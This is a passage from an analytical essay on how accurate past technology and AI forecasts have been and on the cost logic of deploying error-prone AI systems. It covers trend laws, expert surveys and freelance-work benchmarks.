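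In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in mid-2026, Brooks says that some of his dates were probably wildly optimistic, even though the predictions will hold. For example, he predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was under 8.5%. He settled seven predictions early in that review, six of them in his favour. The seventh was that there would be frequent tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026, and he admitted he had been too optimistic.

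A stricter grader would give him a lower score. He predicted that a generally accepted "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as that thing, though he says he was lucky with the date and had no idea what the invention would be. But language models, the field's greatest commercial success, are a form of deep learning, so the prediction hasn't come true if read literally.

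Brooks also added a grade called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have happened but differ from what companies promised. He applies it to driverless taxis because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck. The distinction is sensible, but he introduced it seven years after making the predictions, and it softens verdicts that might otherwise have been "too pessimistic".

He was better than most forecasters at reporting what he had missed. For example, he had made no prediction about the growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had launched 46 times when he wrote his list and 582 times eight years later, an increase of about 38% a year.

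### How much anyone can say about calibration

These forecasts include enough probabilities to test calibration, but there are too few results to test it well. If a forecaster gave 84 unrelated events a 70% chance each, the share that happened would fall outside 60 to 80% about one time in twenty, even with perfect calibration. The tournament has produced only 38 results across all subjects, with probabilities of every size. The earlier calculation suggests that its four AI results may amount to little more than one or two independent tests.

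The forecasts also cover short periods. Steinhardt's questions ran for one to four years, the tournament's resolved questions for about three, and the grading of *AI 2027* covers less than two. The first AI Impacts survey and Brooks's list are older, but the survey turned ten only this year and Brooks's list will turn ten in 2028. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out, experts can't have a track record on general intelligence, because it hasn't arrived.

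The best evidence on probability forecasts made decades ahead comes from world politics. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, collected experts' forecasts about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which countries' borders would change. The forecasts covered 5, 10 and 25 years, so the last ones fell due in 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) analyses them.

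Specialists beat generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, but they had no advantage in forecasting border changes, even at short range. Accuracy on both subjects fell as forecasts extended further ahead, and it fell faster for borders. Tetlock and his colleagues chose subjects that seldom change, to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. AI is a much harder subject by that standard, since the best score on the MATH benchmark rose from 7% to 50% in less than a year.

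## Whether forecasts overestimate or underestimate progress

A hit rate shows how often forecasters were wrong, but not whether they expected too much progress or too little. The signed error, which is the actual date minus the predicted date, shows both the direction and size of a mistake. Simon and Newell's chess prediction has a signed error of 1997 − 1967 = +30 years, and the plus sign means they overestimated progress.

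| Prediction | Made | Predicted for | Happened | Signed error (years) | Actual wait ÷ predicted wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | 1997 | +30 | 4.0 |
| Supercomputer with 20 quadrillion operations a second | 1999 | 2009 | 2012 | +3 | 1.3 |
| Program beats the best Go players | About 2014 | About 2024 | 2016 | −8 | 0.2 |
| About 50% on the MATH benchmark | 2021 | 2025 | 2022 | −3 | 0.2 |
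| Good high-school history essay | 2016 | 2026 | About 2023 | −3 | 0.7 |
| Nanotubes replace silicon in chips | 1999 | 2019 | Not by 2026 | At least +7 | At least 1.3 |
| Machines can do any human work | 1960 | 1980 | Not by 2026 | At least +46 | At least 3.3 |

These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so their average is no guide to forecasters in general. Averages of signed errors also tend to be positive because the event can't happen before the forecast is made. A forecast made ten years ahead can therefore be at most ten years too pessimistic, but it can be too optimistic by any number of years. Dividing the actual wait by the predicted wait removes this imbalance. Chess took four times as long as Simon and Newell expected, while Go took a fifth of the time experts expected, so the Go forecast was slightly further off in proportion.

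### Missing outcomes and missing predictions

The predictions about nanotubes and human work have not yet come true, so their errors are minimums that rise every year. Leaving them out would make the forecasts look much more accurate, with an average error of +3.8 years for the other five compared with at least +10.3 for all seven. The median is a safer measure than the average. It is +3 years for all seven and will stay there however long the two outstanding predictions take, because their errors are already above it.

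Recent forecasts can have the opposite problem. Suppose that in 2016 researchers predicted ten developments for 2036, and five arrived in 2024 and the other five will arrive in 2048. The average error is zero. But anyone who grades the forecasts in 2026 will see only the five developments that arrived twelve years early, and will conclude that the researchers were far too pessimistic.

Lists of predictions also contain few claims that something will not happen. A prediction that something will exist by 2000 can fail only if progress is too slow, so a list of such predictions can only reveal overestimates. The economist John Kay noticed an underestimate in Kahn and Wiener's 1967 predictions. They expected people to use terminals connected to a huge central computer and did not foresee that processing would become cheap enough for people to own computers. Someone grading their list of innovations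 would not count this mistake.

It can also be hard to show that nobody foresaw an invention. One reader of *Futurism's Track Record*, an essay about old predictions, gave home computers and the web as examples of unforeseen inventions. Another replied that Murray Leinster had described networked home computers in a 1946 story. But a third pointed out that science-fiction writers published so many stories that one of them will fit almost any invention.

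### Forecasting by fitted trends

Prices are easier to grade than inventions. A technology on sale has a price every year, so every forecast gets an outcome, and the price can turn out higher or lower than predicted. The usual mechanical method is to fit a curve to past prices and extend it. In the generalized form of Moore's law, the cost *p* falls by a constant percentage each year:

*p*(*t*) = *p*(0) × e^(−*mt*),

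where *t* is the number of years and *m* is the rate of improvement. Theodore Wright suggested in 1936, from the example of aeroplanes, that cost depends on how many units manufacturers have ever made. If *x* is that total, Wright's law is

*p* = *B* × *x*^(−*w*),

where *B* and *w* are constants estimated from past data. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*w*), so if *w* is 0.5, each doubling cuts the cost by 29%. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to subsidise a technology. Under Moore's law it gets cheaper with time, whereas under Wright's law somebody has to keep making it.

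Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these two formulas and four others on 62 technologies, ranging from transistors to beer. They fitted each formula to the data up to a past date and compared its forecasts with later costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. They dropped a formula that combined the two laws because it forecast badly, although it fitted past data well. Some technologies were much harder to forecast than others, and this affected accuracy about ten times as much as the choice of formula.

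The two laws perform alike because production of nearly every technology grew exponentially. If production *x* grows in proportion to e^(*gt*), substituting it into Moore's law gives Wright's law with *w* = *m*/*g*. The data therefore can't show whether time or production is responsible for the falling costs. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), when one law overestimates progress, the other usually does too, by a similar amount.

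Forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they are made. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two, giving a range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a typical error of a factor of about five, giving a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for this growth. They treated the logarithm of cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

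*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*).

Each year *y* changes by an average amount *μ*, which is negative if the technology is improving, plus a random shock *n* with standard deviation *K*. The shocks add up over time. To forecast *τ* years ahead, Farmer and Lafond started from the latest cost and extended the average change over the previous *m* years (here *m* is a number of years, not a rate). The expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated *K*², is

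(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

The *τ* inside the bracket comes from the accumulating shocks. The *τ*²/*m* comes from estimating the drift from only *m* yearly changes, because a small error in the estimated drift adds to the forecast error every year. With *m* = 5, the bracket is 1.2 for a one-year forecast, 30 for ten years and 100 for twenty. The typical error is proportional to the square root of the bracket, so it is five times as large at ten years as at one, and about nine times as large at twenty.

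Farmer and Lafond tested the formula against 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. The errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. After they allowed for this, the formula fitted well. For solar panels, it implied that the price would fall by about 10% a year from 2013, with a 5% chance that it would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013.

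Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in either direction up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than the trends implied, although there were fewer data. A real forecaster would probably have overestimated progress more, because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies for not improving significantly over the whole period. One of these was nuclear power, whose cost had risen, and nobody in 1970 could have known to leave it out. Farmer and Lafond mention that for several decades forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

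### Experts and trends in energy

More recent forecasts of energy costs have mostly underestimated progress. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared experts' forecasts of 2019 costs for six energy technologies with forecasts from fitted trends, all made no more than ten years ahead. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that both methods' median forecasts were higher than the actual cost for five of the six technologies. The trend models were more accurate than the experts. The actual cost fell within their ranges much more often, and their median was closer for five of the six technologies.

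Six technologies are a small sample. If each forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, and the errors were unrelated, at least five of the six would be too high about 11% of the time. These errors were also related, since Meng and colleagues think that government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector at once. The experts' narrow ranges are a more general problem. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) notes that retrospective reviews often find experts seriously overconfident.

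The cost of onshore wind energy has fallen faster than most experts expected. Over five years, each doubling of production cut the cost by 35 to 46%, two to four times the long-term rate, according to Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions*. Beiter, Wiser and colleagues found in *Expert Elicitation Survey Predicts 37% to 49% Declines in Wind Energy Costs* that experts in 2020 expected future costs to be half what experts had predicted in 2015. Experts may be cautious partly to protect their reputations. In Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper*, the researcher Gambhir says that experts risk being "laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in ten years, even though solar costs had already fallen that fast.

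### When extrapolation fails

Extending a trend works best with a long record and a short horizon. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test in which researchers fitted Moore's law to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the actual counts for the next four years fell within the predicted range.

Changes in a trend are harder to forecast. *From Sputnik to Starship* estimates that around 2010 the cost of space launches began to fall faster with each doubling of the total payload, so extending the earlier trend would have been too pessimistic. The new trend implies a fall from about $3,800 a kilogram now to $300 in 2040, but only if payloads keep growing by 13.3% a year. A forecaster using Wright's law must therefore also forecast payload growth.

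A trend can also end. *The real cost of sequencing* explains that a long exponential trend is usually a series of S-curves, in which one technology after another improves quickly and then levels off. The trend continues only if a successor is ready in time, and past prices don't show whether one will be.

New technologies have few past prices to extrapolate from, and experts forecast their costs especially badly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes asking experts instead how complex a design is and how much customisation it needs, then looking up how quickly similar technologies became cheaper. When the method's inventors tested it on solar and wind power, their predicted ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%. Even forecasters who know how quickly experience lowers costs have to decide which experience counts. *The structure of technological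 learning* reports that forecasts for machines that make hydrogen from water differ substantially depending on whether they assume that experience with one design or in one region makes the others cheaper.

### Amara's saying

The best-known claim about the direction of forecasting errors comes from Roy Amara, who ran the Institute for the Future, a research organisation. He said that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates this to 1978, but Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, could not establish when Amara said it, and colleagues suggested the 1960s or 1970s. The idea goes back to at least 1965, when the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider wrote that people overestimate what can happen in one year and underestimate what can happen in five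 or ten. He called this "a modern maxim", so he presumably wasn't the first to say it.

Amara didn't specify how long the short run lasts, and others have given different numbers. Bill Gates wrote in 1996 that people overestimate the next two years and underestimate the next ten, according to the quotation site WIST. Notes by Zender quote a later book by Ridley, who thinks people expect too much in the first ten years and too little in the first twenty, and get it about right at fifteen. Gates and Ridley disagree about ten-year forecasts, but Amara's version is consistent with either view.

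To confirm the saying, a researcher would need forecasts of one quantity, made by the same people for several horizons, whose outcomes are all known. The short-range forecasts would have to be too high and the long-range ones too low. This could easily happen if people expect steady growth and a technology grows exponentially. Suppose they expect it to gain 10 million users a year, but it has 2 million after one year and doubles every year after that. After three years, it has 8 million users instead of the expected 30 million. After eight years, it has 256 million instead of the expected 80 million.

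Nobody seems to have run this test on a large set of technologies. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) offers economic reasons instead. Inventors overlook how slowly organisations buy new products, train people to use them and change their routines, and they can't foresee what thousands of firms will later build on an invention. In digital music, for example, the MP3 format solved the technical problem, but record companies had no suitable licences or payment systems, and streaming took another two decades to reorganise the industry.

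The reasons are plausible, but the examples are all technologies that eventually succeeded. A reader of *Futurism's Track Record* recalled predictions that airships, which did not succeed, would capture cities and sink navies. Those predictions were too high in both the short run and the long run. Psychologists have good evidence that people underestimate how long their own tasks will take, and Conversable Economist's *The Planning Fallacy or How I Ever Get Anything Done* (2021) cites engineers' estimates for repairing power stations. This evidence supports the short-run half of the saying, at least for people forecasting their own projects.

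The cost studies show the opposite pattern from Amara's saying. Energy forecasts underestimated progress within ten years, and forecasts in Farmer and Lafond's data slightly overestimated it beyond 11 years. But Amara was talking about technology's effects, and a lower price is only one cause of those, so his saying is better described as untested than refuted.

### Three other proposed patterns

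*Futurism's Track Record* proposes that educated opinion almost always underestimates what will be technically possible. Its author thinks futurists judge possibility better, but expect things too soon and can't tell which inventions people will buy. A common simplification is that forecasters underestimate capability and overestimate use. Kay's example of overestimated use is automated grocery stores, which he considered feasible but unwanted. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* finds that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* forecast breakthrough technologies poorly, and suggests that it paid too much attention to scientific advances and too little to whether products were becoming economically feasible.

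In energy, costs fell faster than experts expected, and *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* reports that energy models also systematically underestimated the deployment of renewables. According to Quartz, adoption lagged behind the falling costs, but energy would fit the pattern only if adoption had also lagged behind forecasts of adoption. Simon and Newell, by contrast, overestimated capability. The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that use is harder to predict than capability and that forecasts of use can be too high or too low.

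Graders have also found that people forecast information technology better than physical technology, but the cost data complicate this. Nagy and colleagues found that information technology improves faster than other technologies but follows the same kind of curve, and Farmer and Lafond found that the faster a technology improves, the less predictable its cost is. In their data, transistors have a *μ* of −0.50 and a *K* of 0.24, while aluminium has a *μ* of −0.02 and a *K* of 0.08. Even if a forecaster knew both trends exactly and the shocks were independent, a ten-year cost forecast would typically be off by a factor of 2.1 for transistors and 1.3 for aluminium.

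But if the trend holds, the cost of transistors falls 150-fold over those ten years. They have practically no chance of becoming more expensive, while aluminium has about a one in five chance. A futurist who writes that computers will be much cheaper is therefore almost certain to be right, and few graders would care if the forecast were off by a factor of two. This probably explains part of why forecasts about information technology have a better record.

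Whether a forecast overestimates or underestimates progress seems to depend at least as much on the subject as on the forecaster's temperament. In the 2022 tournament, the same superforecasters expected too little from AI and too much from hydrogen. Kokotajlo expected rapid progress in AI but was too cautious about Diplomacy, and Brooks, a sceptic, was too optimistic about space tourism. Chess does fit the idea that enthusiasts expect too much and sceptics too little, since Simon was too optimistic about it and Dreyfus too doubtful. A fair test of that idea would need enthusiasts and sceptics to give dates for the same events, as Kurzweil and Kapor did for a single one.

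### The argument from past failure

People often dismiss forecasts of human-level machine intelligence because earlier ones failed. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. Past forecasts of human-level machines failed because they were too early.
2. Present forecasts resemble them in the ways that made them fail.
3. When forecasts of one kind keep failing in one direction, people should discount new ones in that direction.

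If all three are true, people should expect such machines later than present forecasters do.

These forecasts did fail, but like Armstrong and Sotala's 15 failed predictions, they don't include those of the most cautious forecasters. Nobody can yet say whether a forecast of 2060 is too early or too late, and the computer scientists who in 1972 expected to wait more than fifty years were right. A defender of the argument can fairly reply, about the early wave of optimism, that most of those surveyed in 1972 were wrong and that Simon and Minsky were among the most knowledgeable people in the field. More recently, though, forecasters have been too pessimistic about several narrower tasks.

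Present forecasts may also differ from past ones. Simon had a handful of programs to go on, whereas forecasters now have years of test scores and systems that millions of people use, and many give probabilities. However, trends in test scores only help predict future scores, and there is no long record of general intelligence to extend. Someone still has to judge what score would amount to human-level ability, and the 56-year gap between the answers to AI Impacts' two questions suggests that this judgement is still largely guesswork. Present forecasts are therefore better than the old ones about the next few years, but not obviously better about when machines will reach human-level ability.

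The third premise has a subtler problem, because people would see a long series of failed forecasts even if the next one were correct. Suppose that human-level machines arrive in 2040, and that every year since 1956 somebody has predicted them within twenty years. Only the forecasts made in 2020 or later are correct. In 2026, every forecast whose deadline has passed is wrong, but the one made that year is right.

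A person who makes the same prediction every year provides no information, so even a correct prediction deserves no credit. This is a reason to give the forecast less weight, not to expect a later date. A reader who ignores the forecast has to use other evidence, which might suggest an earlier or later date. For example, *Futurism's Track Record* mentions that very few leading intellectuals in 1955 thought human-level machines were feasible, and many more do now.

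Past errors suggest very different adjustments to a current forecast. The AI Impacts survey of December 2024 gave 2042 for high-level machine intelligence, a wait of about 18 years. The wait will be four times as long, until about 2096, if the researchers are as wrong as Simon and Newell were about chess, and a fifth as long, until about 2028, if they are as wrong as the experts were about Go.

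## When a system worse than a person is worth using

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey estimate when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. Employers have no reason to wait that long before using machines. A machine that makes more mistakes than a competent worker can still be worth using if it is cheap and its mistakes do little harm. But if some of its mistakes are disastrous, a machine may not be worth using even if it makes fewer of them than the worker would.

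### What "human level" can mean

Whether a machine has reached human level depends partly on which people one compares it with. In a large field study of customer support, an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average, and less experienced workers gained the most, according to *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026). *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) notes that expert staff gained little or nothing. This is probably because the assistant's suggestions were better than a beginner's answers but no better than an expert's. Similarly, *Good Applications for Crummy Machine Translation* (Church and Hovy, 1991) quotes a 1966 finding that correcting a machine's translations tended to "impede the rapid translators and assist the slow translators".

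An error rate also doesn't show when a few mistakes are far more costly than the rest. Suppose a clerk makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 forms, and each costs $20 to correct. A machine makes only 50 mistakes in the same number of forms. Of these, 49 cost $20 each, but one costs the firm $5,000. The machine's mistakes cost $5,980 in total, about three times the clerk's $2,000, even though it makes half as many.

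The widest gap in AI performance has been between single tasks and whole projects. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on 220 office tasks from 44 occupations, which took experts about seven hours each. Other experts compared the results with a professional's work without knowing which was which. They rated the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the professional 47.6% of the time. In the same month, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents (programs that carry out many steps by themselves) on complete freelance projects. The best agent matched the freelancer on 2.5% of them.

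The type of work probably explains this more than length does, because the freelance projects include a lot of design, video and 3D modelling. Length could still matter, since the projects took people 29 hours on average and errors add up over many steps. If a machine gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time and nobody corrects it, the whole project comes out right only 60% of the time, compared with 90% for a person who gets each step right 99% of the time. But the evidence on length is mixed. Models did worse on the longer office tasks, while Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that success on the freelance projects did not fall as the human working time rose.

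The freelance scores have risen quickly. The best was 15.8% in July 2026, and Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* gives 41.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the ranking of 10 November. Even a score near 100% would not mean that machines could do a freelancer's whole job, because both tests use well-defined and fairly self-contained work, as Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*.

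### The cost rule

An employer can avoid arguing about human level by comparing costs. The machine is the better choice if

*p*ₘ + *e*ₘ*L* < *p*ₕ + *e*ₕ*L*,

where *p* is the price of one piece of work, *e* is the share of pieces with an error, and *L* is the error cost, the loss from one mistake that nobody catches. The small letters stand for machine and human.

Suppose a person charges $10 per piece of work and gets 1% of pieces wrong, while a machine costs $0.10 per piece and gets 8% wrong. The machine saves $9.90 per piece but makes 0.07 more errors on average. It is cheaper overall if an error costs less than $9.90 ÷ 0.07, or about $141. If an error costs $1,000, the average total per piece is $0.10 + $80 = $80.10 for the machine and $10 + $10 = $20 for the person.

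Checking the machine's work changes the result. If a reviewer charges $3 and catches 80% of the errors, the machine's total at $1,000 an error falls to $0.10 + $3 + $16 = $19.10, slightly less than the person's. But the employer could also have the person's work checked on the same terms, for a total of $10 + $3 + $2 = $15, which is cheaper still.

| Cost of one error | Machine alone | Machine with reviewer | Person alone | Person with reviewer |
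|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $1.70 | $3.42 | $10.20 | $13.04 |
| $100 | $8.10 | $4.70 | $11.00 | $13.20 |
| $500 | $40.10 | $11.10 | $15.00 | $14.00 |
| $1,000 | $80.10 | $19.10 | $20.00 | $15.00 |

With these numbers, the machine alone is cheapest when an error costs less than about $47. The machine with a reviewer is cheapest from there to about $707, and a person with a reviewer is cheapest above that.

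Once a machine is this cheap, a further price cut hardly matters. Making the machine free would raise the limit for using it without a reviewer only from $141 to $143, while halving its error rate to 4% would raise the limit to $330.

The $143 limit is about 14 times the person's fee, and that ratio is more useful than the dollar figure. A job with a low fee can still lead to an expensive mistake. A mistake on a $10 poster may cost no more than another poster, but a mistake in a $10 translation of a medicine label could easily cost more than $143.

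### The rule applied to office work

Patwardhan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, made a similar calculation for their office tasks. The expert's work cost $361 on average, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes and cost $86. They assumed that the reviewer does the task from scratch whenever the model's work isn't good enough. The expected cost is then

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*,

where *M* is the model's price, *R* the cost of the review, *H* the cost of the expert's work, and *w* the share of tasks on which the model's work is good enough. For OpenAI's GPT-5, *M* was about 76 cents and *w* was 39%, so the total was about $307. On price alone GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than the expert. After the cost of reviewing and redoing the work, it was 1.18 times cheaper.

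Trying the model first saves money if *w* is greater than (*M* + *R*) ÷ *H*, which is about 24%. So a model can be worth trying even if its work is unusable three times out of four. For OpenAI's older GPT-4o, *w* was only 12.5%, so trying it first would have raised the cost by about 11%.

The calculation is biased against the model because it includes no cost for reviewing the expert's work. But it also favors the model by assuming that reviewers always judge correctly, when the expert graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

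It also leaves out catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures, or about 1.8% of all tasks, as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. If reviewers missed one in five of these mistakes, and people never made them, an average loss of about $15,000 per missed mistake would cancel the $54 saved on each task. Many office mistakes cost less than that, but a wrong diagnosis could cost far more.

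The machine's price isn't always negligible either. The Center for AI Safety let Claude Fable 5, the model that scored 15.8%, spend up to $150 on each freelance project. If it had spent $150 every time, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the freelancers. Actual spending was presumably lower, since the testers set the limit so that not too many projects would reach it.

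### Errors that reviewers miss

A reviewer's 80% catch rate depends on how visible the errors are. One freelance project called for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a good-looking picture, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. The Center for AI Safety notes that a judge has to open the 3D file to see these flaws.

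Replacing the human reviewer with a program makes checking cheaper but less reliable. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate on four earlier models matched the human judges' rate. The automated judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human judges passed 6.25%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. The automated judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could help a buyer choose between models but not decide whether to accept a piece of work.

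A more accurate machine can do more damage if its errors are harder to catch. Suppose its error rate falls from 8% to 3%, but the reviewer catches only 40% of the errors instead of 80% because the remaining ones look more convincing. The share of work with an uncaught error then rises from 1.6% to 1.8%.

In the example with $1,000 errors, the machine with a reviewer beats the unreviewed person only if the reviewer catches at least 79% of the errors, which leaves almost no room for lapses in attention. A reviewer who finds 92 of every 100 pieces correct may well start to skim, and the temptation grows as the machine improves. An employer can measure the real catch rate by planting known errors, but this makes checking more expensive.

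### Who pays for a mistake, and who would have had nothing

The rule also uses a single number for the cost of an error, although different people may bear parts of that cost. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* lists liability frameworks among the things companies need before they can deploy AI. Suppose an error costs $1,000, but customers bear $900 of that and cannot recover it. The firm then loses only $100 per error, so the unreviewed machine costs it less than the person ($8.10 against $11). Counting everyone's losses, the machine costs $80.10 and the person $20. A law that makes the firm pay the full $1,000 would reverse its choice. Liability can also discourage firms from using machines, if courts or customers punish a machine's mistake more harshly than a person's.

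For some users, the alternative to the machine is no service at all. Someone who values a translated letter at $4 will not pay a translator $10. A machine that charges $0.10 and translates correctly 92% of the time provides $3.68 of value on average, so it is worth using as long as a mistake costs less than about $45. The translator's lower error rate doesn't affect this decision, because the user would not have hired the translator anyway. Comparisons with human performance therefore understate the value of error-prone machines to people who can't afford good help.

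Another omitted harm is to future employers, who may have fewer experts if machines take over the simple work that junior staff learn from. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) presents a model in which this harm can exceed the immediate gains. Of the studies it cites, some find that young workers have lost work so far, and others that they have gained jobs and pay.

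### Church and Hovy on poor translations

Kenneth Church, of AT&T Bell Laboratories, and Eduard Hovy, of the University of Southern California, argued that the success of a poor system depends mostly on choosing the right use for it. They wanted a use that:

- sets reasonable expectations;
- makes economic sense;
- attracts the intended users;
- relies on the machine's strengths without competing with people's;
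- makes clear what the system can and cannot do;
- helps the field advance towards a sensible long-term goal.

The last condition matters to researchers more than to buyers.

Their example of a bad use is having professional translators turn a machine's output into polished text. In one Canadian evaluation, this cost 26% more than human translation. The translation step was cheaper, but revision cost more than twice as much. In another Canadian trial, people working without the machine were about twice as fast, and none of the participants wanted to keep using the machine. In one text, the machine had put a French article before each name in a long list of crop varieties, and translators had to delete the articles one by one.

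A reader could have skipped over those articles. Church and Hovy therefore preferred to offer rough translations directly to readers who wanted speed. Two research centres, in Italy and Tennessee, did this from 1963 to 1973 without any editing. In a survey of their users, 96% had recommended the service to colleagues or would do so, even though users called 21% of the text unintelligible and said it took almost twice as long to read as ordinary English. Most users (87%) preferred the machine translation if a human one took three times as long to arrive. The survey probably missed people who had given up on the service, but at least one user understated his satisfaction because he feared that praise would stop the improvements.

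A rough translation can also help a reader decide whether to pay for a good one, as Translation, Theory and Technology describes. The machine's errors then do little harm unless they lead the reader to discard something important.

This theory explains the early results well, but Church and Hovy knew most of those results when they wrote their conditions. Dictation software is a fairer test, and it failed with office workers for the same reason as the edited translations, because corrections took too long. Their case against heavy correction has held up less well as a general rule. GPT-5 saved money even when a person had to review everything and redo most of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a review in which most workplace experiments found productivity gains of 15 to 30%. The condition about economic sense still holds, but better machines now meet it in uses that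 Church and Hovy rejected.

### Christensen on the bottom of the market

Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School made the best-known argument that inferior products can displace better ones. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) and a later book, he argued that established firms keep improving their products until the products do more than most customers need. A newcomer can then start by selling a simpler, cheaper product to undemanding customers or to people who had bought nothing before. The established firms could respond but don't, and they lose their market as the newcomer's product improves.

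Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh checked the 77 examples in Christensen's first two books by asking experts on each case whether it fit the theory. King (2017), in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, reports that only seven (9%) matched all four parts of it:

- In about 30% of the cases, the leading firms were not steadily improving their products.
- In nearly 80%, improvement had not gone beyond what customers wanted.
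- In almost 40%, the leading firms were unable to respond.
- In almost 40%, the newcomer did not displace them.

King counts 82 experts, while MIT Sloan Management Review's *Debating Disruptive Innovation* gives 79. King was already a critic of the theory and had published two articles on its flaws (in 1999 and 2001, according to Tuck School of Business' *Deflating Disruption Theory*). But he and Baatartogtokh gave the theory the benefit of the doubt whenever experts on a case disagreed, according to the notes to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*. The examples were also Christensen's own, which should have helped his theory.

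The 9% still needs careful reading because the total could never have been higher than 22%. Only 17 of the 77 cases passed the test about exceeding customers' needs, according to Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015). That test was demanding, since the survey asked whether products had improved faster than "most customers could absorb". According to Ivey Publishing, two writers disputed the conclusions in the same journal. King accepts that disruption sometimes happens.

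An inferior product can succeed without meeting all four conditions. It needs buyers who find it good enough for the price, but established firms don't have to collapse. The 9% is therefore not the success rate of inferior products. Nobody can calculate that rate from Christensen's books, because he chose cases to illustrate disruption and had no reason to list the cheap, poor products that failed.

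Freelance work may be a current example. Upwork, a large freelance marketplace, told investors in early 2026 that AI was reducing contracts of $500 or less, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). Entry-level projects there fell by 29.3% in the first half of the year, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. The steeper fall in entry-level projects fits the idea of entry at the bottom, but the overall fall suggests that larger jobs are affected too, or that something besides AI is reducing demand. The example would probably fail King and Baatartogtokh's test, since there is little sign that freelancers had become better than their clients needed. Clients may have found that a free or nearly free AI-made poster was good enough.

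### Acemoglu and Restrepo on "so-so" technologies

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo study what happens to workers when a machine is only just worth using. Automation takes tasks away from people (the displacement effect). It can also lower costs, so that the economy grows and employers need more people for other tasks (the productivity effect). New kinds of work can also add jobs. A "so-so" technology replaces workers but raises productivity very little, so it creates little demand for workers in other tasks.

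The cost rule shows why firms might adopt such machines. When an error costs $1,000, an employer who replaces an unreviewed person with a reviewed machine saves 90 cents out of $20. The worker loses $10 of work, the reviewer gains $3, and there is almost no saving to pass on to customers. When an error costs $20, replacing the person with an unreviewed machine saves $8.50 out of $10.20. A firm looking only at its costs would make both changes. Any machine that has just become cheaper than a person saves little at first, so many technologies may start out as so-so and improve later.

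Evidence on industrial robots supports the claim about displacement. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* cites an estimate by Acemoglu and Restrepo that one more robot per thousand American workers lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. But *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes another estimate, in which each robot displaced about two manufacturing jobs while total local employment held steady because services grew. Neither estimate measures how much the robots raised productivity, so neither can show that the robots were so-so.

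*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) attributes slower employment growth across the American economy over three decades to faster displacement, fewer new tasks and weaker productivity growth. We would expect this pattern if so-so technologies had spread, but productivity growth could have slowed for reasons unrelated to automation.

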